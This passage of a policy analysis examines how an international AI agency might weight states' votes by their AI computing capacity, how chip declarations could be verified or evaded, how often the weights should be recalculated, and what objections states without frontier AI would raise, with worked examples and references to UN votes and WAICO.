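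Two states could declare the same leased chips, as Malaysia and China might with the cluster planned for ByteDance. A treaty could rule out open double counting by crediting only the host, but the agency would still have to compare the two states' declarations to find errors. The agency would also need a common date for all members' counts, as the IHO has, so that chips moved between countries could not be counted in one in March and in another in June.

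A state that wanted to conceal compute could put it in military sites, or divide it among sites too small to report. Chips divided this way may still be usable for training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites developers who have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It's unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

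A state could also exaggerate and conceal at the same time. If it declared 35,000 H100-equivalents of old, idle chips and hid new chips of the same capacity, its total and its number of votes would be correct, and an audit of the total would find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need a list of sites and chips even if the voting formula uses only one number for each country.

### What could check a declaration

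Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. European, American and British policies have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and Ansari finds that none of the three has established an independent technical check. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, and the other columns apply these methods to declarations of compute:

| Check | Overstatement | Concealment | Readiness |
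|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records and a registry | Catches chips that no company made or that two states claim | Catches registered chips that nobody declares | Near-term for a registry |
| Customs data | Can show that a state declares far more than it imported | Can show the reverse, but misses smuggling and domestic chips | Usable now |
| Power use | Catches sites that draw too little | Can reveal large undeclared sites | Usable now for rough estimates |
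| Satellite and infrared images | Catch sites that don't exist | Can reveal large sites, but not the chips inside | Usable now for rough detection |
| Inspections | Catch missing or broken chips | Work only where inspectors can go | Usable now |
| Location checks | Catch missing or unpowered chips | Miss chips that never connect | Near-term, using software |
| On-chip metering | Catches idle chips | Misses chips without working meters | Needs research |

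Most of these checks catch overstatement more easily than understatement, because a state that overstates would have to show chips it doesn't have. In the example, the small state's 39,000 imaginary H100-equivalents should draw about 26 megawatts, on top of about 133 megawatts for its real ones. An agency with access to electricity records could notice that a sixth of the expected power was missing. The dominant state's 35,000 hidden units would draw about 23 megawatts, in a country whose declared AI chips used about 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors could easily miss that, especially if the units were inside an existing data centre.

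Power readings can also mislead, because they don't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A state could therefore support a false declaration by running other machines, though it would have to pay for the electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

Location checks would be more precise. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. A state couldn't pass the check for a chip that doesn't exist, and a chip with a secure identity couldn't be counted in two countries at once. But a state could still hide a chip by keeping it offline.

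A registry offers a better chance of finding hidden chips, because it starts with the manufacturers. Each chip could keep one number for life, just as a ship keeps its IMO number even if its name, owner or flag changes, according to IMO's *Council, 135th session (C 135)* (2025). Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitably advanced chips in 2023, so recording each chip at the factory is feasible. If the registry showed that 300,000 chips had gone to a country that declared only 250,000, the agency could ask where the other 50,000 were.

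That would work only for chips made after the registry began, by companies that took part. ChinaTalk's April estimate attributes about half the compute inside China to Chinese-made chips, which a registry without Chinese manufacturers would miss. Customs records can't fill that gap, and they also miss most smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

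The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a registry that relies on reports from owners. Owners would also have to report transfers and identify the users of their clusters, which would help the agency match claims for leased chips. These requirements would be less useful for finding an owner who reported nothing, unless the agency also had sales records.

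On-chip meters would count the operations a chip performs, which would help with both training limits and declarations. The H100 chip already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against deliberate tampering. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if development began now, an agency could not rely on them until about 2032. Ansari argues that secure meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

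Other members would help police overstatement, because one state's false claim reduces everyone else's share of the votes. They have less reason to report concealment, since a rival's hidden chips leave them with a larger share. They might still report it if they feared what the rival was building, but intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they found a secret site.

If the agency counted only chips that inspectors had seen, the main problem would be states hiding chips, and the votes they gained by disclosing them might only partly offset the duties. In the example, each unit the dominant state discloses earns it votes worth $1,250 but costs it $3,000 in duties. A 40% cap would remove that compensation.

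## Recalculating votes as AI capacity spreads or concentrates

Even honest declarations would soon be out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports 3.3-fold growth per year. At that rate, about 70% of the world's AI compute is always less than a year old. An agency that weighted votes by compute would have to decide how often to recalculate them. Which countries gained from that decision would depend on whether compute was spreading to more countries or concentrating in a few.

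### The American share

So far compute has become more concentrated. According to Banyan Hill, the American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% a year until 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI produced the data but gives no yearly figures in its own summary. Banyan Hill's figures are consistent with Epoch AI's total since 2022, because recent chips make up most of the supply.

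China's supply of AI computing power seems to be growing more slowly than the world's. In *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Baptista and Pan cite a forecast that AI chip shipments in China will rise by 19% in 2026. The average chip shipped there would have to become about twice as powerful within a year for China's supply to keep pace with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

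American policy may concentrate compute further. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. A former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* said the four Asian countries were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports analysts expect slower investment there, particularly in Malaysia.

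US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicts that the United States will have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). He was describing AI as a strategic contest with China, so the prediction may be partly a boast.

### Forecasts of a wider spread

Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have just under 70% of AI capacity in 2031, China about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%. The largest announced projects outside the United States, China and Europe come to 5 gigawatts each in the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Even if companies build all of them, these projects will make up only about 6% of the 370 gigawatts forecast worldwide.

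If votes were proportional to these shares and decisions required a two-thirds majority, the United States could still pass any decision alone in 2031, but by only two or three percentage points. In an alternative scenario, an ambitious European building programme raises Europe's share to 15% and lowers the United States' share by about nine points. The United States would then need partners. These shares measure electrical power, which overstates China's compute.

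Construction speed could also change the shares. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimate that a large project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second for value, behind the UAE, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A shortage of grid connections in Texas could therefore eventually leave the United States with fewer votes in an international agency. The model leaves out China, and its main estimates do not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran, which has made Gulf sites riskier.

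### Compute and capability

Votes allocated exactly by compute could still fail to reflect which states have dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute. If only those two states voted, in that ratio, the United States would have 94% of the votes and China 6%. The ratio is much larger than the five to one in the earlier vote-share estimates, probably because it refers to training compute, as Heffernan describes it, and not to all AI chips.

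The lag is short partly because the compute needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and China's training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the combined gain is about tenfold a year. China would then make up a 16-fold deficit in a little over fourteen months. Heffernan reports a similar figure, about thirteen months, from the Institute for Progress. The institute thinks Chinese companies recover roughly half of that time by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's embassy has denied accusations that one company, Moonshot, did this.

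Most Chinese AI companies also let anyone download their best models. A state with very few chips can therefore get a model about as good as the best American models from six months earlier, and its votes won't change.

Compute is still a reasonable guide to who will build the next dangerous model, since the states with the most chips usually build such models first. It also limits how many copies of a model a state can run. But it is a much worse guide to who could misuse a model that is already public, so weighting votes by compute makes more sense for rules on new training runs than for rules on misuse.

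Basing votes on test scores wouldn't solve the problem. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, according to Heffernan. Votes in proportion to those ratings would split 50.7% to 49.3%. But only the difference between two Arena ratings means anything, so adding 1,000 points to both would leave the ranking unchanged, yet it would bring the votes even closer together.

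### Automatic and negotiated changes

Coffee exporters' votes are recalculated every year without anyone's consent, as investors' votes were in Intelsat after 1973. The International Hydrographic Organization collects new tonnage figures every three years. That schedule works for ships, but at the growth rate Emberson reports, the world's compute would multiply 36-fold between counts. Just before each new count, votes would still be based on the ownership of an amount of compute equal to about 3% of the current world total.

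The IMF leaves quota changes to negotiation. Its members review quotas at least every five years, but a change needs an 85% majority and the consent of each country whose quota would change. The reform they agreed in 2010 took effect only in 2016, after a long delay in the US Congress, and the review that ended in 2023 proposed raising every quota by half, which would leave each country's share unchanged. Compute shares can move much faster than shares of the world economy, so votes in an AI agency with the same procedure would probably become outdated sooner.

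### Five years under three rules

Suppose the United States starts with 75% of the world's compute, China with 15% and the other members with 10%. These shares have been stable for several years, but from now on American compute doubles each year while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. This is a much faster spread than Europe 2031 expects, chosen to show how the rules differ. The table gives the American and Chinese vote shares, in that order:

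| Year | Annual recalculation | Average of the last three years' shares | Frozen at year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% / 15.0% | 75.0% / 15.0% | 75% / 15% |
| 2 | 70.6% / 17.6% | 73.5% / 15.9% | 75% / 15% |
| 3 | 65.8% / 20.5% | 70.4% / 17.7% | 75% / 15% |
| 4 | 60.6% / 23.7% | 65.6% / 20.6% | 75% / 15% |
| 5 | 55.1% / 26.9% | 60.5% / 23.7% | 75% / 15% |

If decisions need two thirds of the votes, the United States can no longer decide alone from year 3 under annual recalculation, or from year 4 under the three-year average. If weights are frozen, it can still decide alone in year 5, when it has 55% of the compute.

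At an 80% threshold, the United States has a veto throughout. China gains one when its share of the votes passes 20%, in year 3 with annual recalculation and in year 4 with the average. With frozen weights, China never gains a veto, although it has 27% of the compute by the end.

When compute concentrates, freezing the weights protects the other members instead. The following results apply the same three rules to Banyan Hill's figures for new computing power, treating the first half of 2026 as a full year. At a two-thirds threshold, annual recalculation would have let the United States decide alone from 2025. A three-year average would have given it 64% to 66% of the votes in 2025 and 70% or 71% in 2026, so it would have needed partners for one more year. If the weights had been frozen in 2022, it would still need partners.

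Recalculating votes can also remove a state's veto. If China had about 40% of the compute in early 2022, as the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggest, an agency that froze its voting weights then would still give China a veto over decisions that need two thirds of the vote. Annual recalculation would have removed that veto by 2025.

### Averages and floors

Averaging also reduces the effect of measurement errors. If one newly discovered data centre pushed a state's measured share over a threshold, an annual recalculation could give that state a veto immediately and take it away after a correction. The treaty could instead require two successive counts above or below the threshold before a state gains or loses a veto.

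The drafters would have to specify whether to average each country's share of chips or its number of chips. The table averages shares, so each year counts equally. The coffee agreement averages quantities, which works because coffee exports don't double every year. Averaging the number of AI chips would smooth the votes less than averaging shares, because the latest year would count the most. In year 5 of the example, it would make up about 60% of the three-year total, and the United States would have 58% of the votes instead of 60.5%.

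If a floor prevented any member's vote share from falling by more than two percentage points a year, the United States would have 67% in year 5, just enough to decide alone. If China and the others divided the remaining 33% by compute, China would have 19.8%, just too little to veto decisions that require 80%. In this example, the United States would lose its power to decide alone and China would gain a veto in year 6, three years later than without the floor.

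A permanent floor can be less generous. A guarantee of 83% of the original share, like the one for Intelsat's founders, would leave the United States in this example with at least 62.3% of the votes. The United States would still lose the ability to decide alone in year 3, as it would without a floor, but it would never need more than about 4.4 percentage points from other members to reach two thirds. This may be a reasonable concession to get the leading state to join.

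### Expiry clauses

The founders could also freeze the weights for, say, three years and then let them expire. Which states gained from delay would then depend on what happened if members couldn't agree on new weights. If the old weights stayed in force, as Intelsat's did for three extra years, the states that benefited from them could wait. If the agency lapsed, a government that wanted no limits on AI could refuse every proposal until the deadline. If votes became equal, small states would have the best reason to delay.

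If states cannot agree on new weights, the safest fallback is probably to recalculate them automatically from the latest inspected figures. This would keep the agency running and prevent any state from preserving outdated weights by stalling. However, the states whose compute had grown fastest would still be better off without a deal.

### The leader's choice

A leading state that expects its share to fall has a reason to reject automatic recalculation, because it would be agreeing in advance to give up control. But if the American government believes Bessent's prediction, it should want votes to follow compute, since with 80% of the votes it could decide alone even at an 80% threshold. Other governments might accept the same rule because they expect the American share to fall. This disagreement could make an automatic rule easier to negotiate, although the side that turned out to be wrong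 would want to change it.

In the example, the United States still has 70.6% of the votes in year 2 under annual recalculation. If amendments needed only two thirds of the votes, it could freeze the weights that year and keep control indefinitely. Amendments to the recalculation rule should therefore also need the support of most member states, each with one vote.

The recalculation rule also determines how quickly American limits on rented chips would reduce China's votes. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that China gets 24% of its AI compute by renting chips abroad. The companies renting out those chips have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop their Chinese customers, and American companies might take the chips over. If the agency credited compute to the user's country and China's share was 15% including rented chips,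 losing all the rented chips to American companies would reduce its vote by 3.6 percentage points at the next annual count. The three-year average would limit the first year's loss to 1.2 points, and frozen weights would prevent the loss.

This is a good reason for other states to want some delay, since a government can change an export rule much faster than those states can build data centres. But a delay long enough to limit the effect of export controls on votes would also keep votes from following real changes in who has the chips. A three-year average seems a better compromise than annual counts or a permanent base year, though with supply growing this fast, even that could leave votes well behind those changes.

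## Objections from states without frontier AI

Most governments would have almost no votes under any rule that recalculates votes by compute. Many of these states also have little part in existing talks on AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, were not represented in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

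### A say for everyone affected

The most basic objection is that a state's right to take part shouldn't depend on what it owns. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, countries without AI chips would suffer too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026). Developing countries had asked for the same thing a year earlier, when Iraq called for their "full inclusion" on behalf of China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

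This principle doesn't directly imply one vote per state. Equal votes give a country of 100,000 people as much weight as one of 1.4 billion, so each citizen of the small country counts 14,000 times as much as a citizen of the large one. A seat at the table could also mean only a right to speak, which a state could have with very few votes.

Defenders of weighted votes reply that an agency without the leading AI states would have little to regulate. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. Mills reports that the United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The 22 could set up such a body with equal votes, but it would have few frontier models to inspect.

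But extra votes might not persuade the United States to join. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel that reviews research on AI and has no power over any company. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a major overreach and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

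Giving the United States a majority of the votes would partly meet that concern. But at the Security Council in September, the American representative opposed global governance of AI altogether, according to the Russian outlet CNews. No voting formula would satisfy a government that held firmly to that position.

### Two UN votes under other rules

In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Russian site Nakanune reports that Brazil, Egypt, India and China were among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

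EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, based on the UN's press release, while Sputnik reports 42. The EconoTimes article also shows that the vote was a poor measure of how many states want an equal say over AI. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was meant to influence a separate UN process before talks on that process had begun. Mexico voted in favour but had reservations.

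Even so, the two votes show how much the voting rule matters. The table applies several rules to them, again giving the United States 75% of the world's AI compute:

| Rule | Scientific panel (117–2) | Russian draft (79–57) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the states voting yes or no | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of the states voting yes or no | Passes | Fails, with 58% |
| Most of the UN's 193 members | Passes | Fails, with 41% |
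| Most of the votes, weighted by compute | Fails | Fails |

If votes had been weighted by compute, the United States alone could have blocked a panel that its allies in Europe and Asia supported. This is a strong reason not to use compute weights in bodies that study AI or give advice, since those bodies can work without American consent. It is a weaker argument against compute weights in an inspection agency, which would need access to American data centres.

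### Influence outside the meeting room

Equal votes can also hide who is really in control. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that other countries have to follow in practice. They say European regulation similarly spreads to countries that had no part in writing it.

Votes are of little use to governments that can't afford to send anyone who understands the proposals. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership, lists that session for New York in 2027.

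Weighted voting wouldn't stop the informal pressure on small states, although its supporters can fairly say that it at least puts the inequality in writing. A small state would still depend on American chips and software, and it would have less to bargain with. An equal vote gives its government something to trade for money or access, even if that vote never decides an outcome.

### Chips, wealth and export controls

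Another objection is that a state's compute reflects how rich it already was and whether suppliers were willing to sell to it. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which investment in AI brings influence over the rules, and that influence then protects the investment. They report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. They also cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. Under a compute formula, a country that educated those researchers would get no votes for them, while the country that hired them might build more data centres and gain votes.

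If votes followed compute, an American refusal to license chips for Brazil or Indonesia would deny those countries votes as well as chips. A paper from China's Fudan University warns that export controls and competing technology alliances may constrain developing countries, which could remain consumers of AI and followers of other countries' rules. China has its own reasons to oppose such controls. When it sponsored a UN resolution on access to AI, its ambassador also urged the United States to lift proposed restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

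An early base year could remove part of the effect of the export controls. The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, so a count from the start of that year would probably give China a larger share than a current count would. But a 2022 base year would not help Zambia, which lacks money as well as chips.

Weighting votes by payments would also help China more than Zambia. The Board of Peace, which President Trump launched to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza, offers influence for money. Its January 2026 charter limits how long member states can serve but waives the limit for those that pay $1 billion. The fee is about 3% of yearly output for a $30 billion economy and 0.003% for a $30 trillion one. Although it buys a longer term rather than extra votes, it excludes poor states just as effectively.

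The usual justification for compute weights is that they bring in states that could defeat the agreement from outside. This defence is reasonable and doesn't require those states to deserve their chips, but it makes their extra votes a concession rather than a right. Other states would then have no reason to grant them a majority if a veto was enough to bring them in. Other states could also ask for something in return, such as guaranteed chip sales to any state that passes the agency's inspections.

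### Rules that protect a lead

States with frontier AI might also use their votes to keep others from catching up. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of everyone in AI and intended to remain so, according to CNews. A government with that aim and a majority of the votes could approve its own companies' training runs and reject their rivals'. Forethought's scheme would let investors in the joint AI project decide whether to allow large training runs outside it.

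A rule that applies equally to everyone can still preserve an existing lead. Suppose an agency bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but lets companies keep using the models they already have. Companies that trained models above the limit before the ban would keep their advantage, because nobody else could train a model with that much compute.

This problem may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, a limit on training initially restricts only those who could exceed it. An American company might have to cancel its next model, while a country without large data centres would lose nothing it can do today. Second, a fixed limit becomes less strict over time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve what would have taken 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP three years earlier. Newcomers could therefore catch up with older models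 while staying within the limit.

That second reason disappears if the agency keeps lowering the limit, as Scher and colleagues would want if the trend continued. Lowering it may well be necessary for safety, but it would also preserve the advantage of any company that could keep its old models. States without frontier AI should therefore examine who can change the limit and what happens to existing models at least as closely as they examine the initial limit.

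States without frontier AI don't all want the same rules. Cuba told the UN committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as in governing it. The 22 countries behind the September declaration wanted tighter control of the companies that already build it. A council dominated by compute holders could disappoint both groups if it were strict with newcomers and lenient with its own members' companies.

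### Whether outvoted states obey

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether weighted voting makes the losing states less likely to comply. Comparing existing organisations doesn't settle the question, because those that weight votes are mostly banks and commodity bodies. A government that loses a vote at the IMF may still comply because it wants a loan, which an AI agency wouldn't offer. Forethought associates unanimity with high compliance, but states may choose unanimity for rules they already intend to follow.

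Speeches at the UN show that many governments want a larger role, but they are weak evidence that those governments would break a rule adopted without their support. A government can call a voting system unfair and still comply because it wants chips or thinks the rule is sensible.

Rich countries outvoted in the UN's Capital Development Fund could help to make it fail because it needed their money. If votes in an AI agency followed compute, the outvoted states would instead mostly be those with few chips, and the agency would depend on them less.

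An agency that weighted votes this way would still need the cooperation of some states without frontier AI. Malaysia hosts data centres for foreign companies, and goods can pass through countries that have no AI industry. A government that resented the agency could delay inspectors or stop checking where imported chips went next, without openly leaving the agreement. The founding states could try to deter this by withholding chips, but they would have to detect it first.

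### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States unhappy with an agency dominated by the United States could also join a different organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* also lists Brazil and reports ten African signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

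In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the organization's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Any sovereign state could join WAICO without accepting particular political values, whereas the Western-led bodies mostly choose members by shared values or ability. Six of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements in the comparison scored zero for attention to the global divide in AI.

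The comparison helps show why WAICO might appeal to states left out elsewhere, but it took WAICO's values from Chinese statements and those of several others from finished legal texts. Most of the researchers also work at a university in Beijing. They do point out WAICO's main weakness, that as of June 2026 nobody had specified who would fund it or make its decisions.

The signing may have settled those questions, but the text of the agreement doesn't seem to be publicly available. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters reports how members will vote or what they will contribute. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source AI, none of which requires a member to stop training a model.

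China would have the same position in WAICO that the United States would have in a worldwide agency. Under a compute formula, China would have about three quarters of the votes even if every country outside the United States and the European Union joined. If it accepted an equal vote instead, that would be some evidence that a leading AI state can accept equal votes, though only weak evidence if WAICO never limits what China can build.

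In a worldwide agency, China gives up less by supporting equal treatment than its potential gain in vote share suggests. A compute formula would raise its share from 0.5% to 15%, but the United States could decide everything by simple majority. The support for the Russian draft showed that China could lead a majority if votes were equal.

### What each compromise would answer

The founders could combine compute weights with other rules, but each rule deals with only some of the objections:

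| Compromise | A say for those affected | Unequal wealth and chip access | Protection of a lead | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic votes | Yes, but usually too small to matter | Slightly | Only with a large pool | Probably little effect |
| Second majority, counting states equally | Yes, as a power to block | Yes, in that vote | Blocks new rules, not existing ones | Fewer states outvoted |
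| Reserved equity | Only if it carries votes | Yes, through free shares | No | A financial reason to obey |

Basic votes are the easiest concession for the leading states to make, because a small pool leaves their control intact. Suppose the 117 states that supported the scientific panel in February's vote held all the compute outside the United States. For them to win a compute-weighted vote, basic votes would have to make up more than about 46% of the total, far above the IMF's 5%.

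Requiring a second majority, counted by member state, would protect poorer states from being outvoted better than any pool of basic votes that the United States is likely to accept. If a proposal needed over half of the compute votes and over half of the 193 member states, the 118 states missing from the seven initiatives could block it by voting together. The United States could also block it with its compute votes alone, so neither side could impose a rule on the other.

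But a power to block would not have helped those states create the panel, and it would not help them tighten a limit that the United States wanted to keep. They could use it to stop a dangerous training run only if large runs legally required approval. An equal chamber for states without large AI capacity could likewise block measures but not pass them on its own.

Reserved equity would suit a joint AI project, which could earn profits, better than an agency. Forethought would divide half of the reserved equity equally among qualifying countries. If 190 countries qualified and the project were worth $1 trillion, each would get a stake from that half worth about $260 million without buying chips or paying for training. A government would have a good reason to follow the rules if breaking them meant losing its stake.

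The shares would compensate those countries for leaving frontier AI to the project, but they might carry no votes. The founders would also decide who was in good standing, so they could take the compensation away. A country that accepted the shares would be safer if that decision also needed a majority of all states in good standing, with one vote each.
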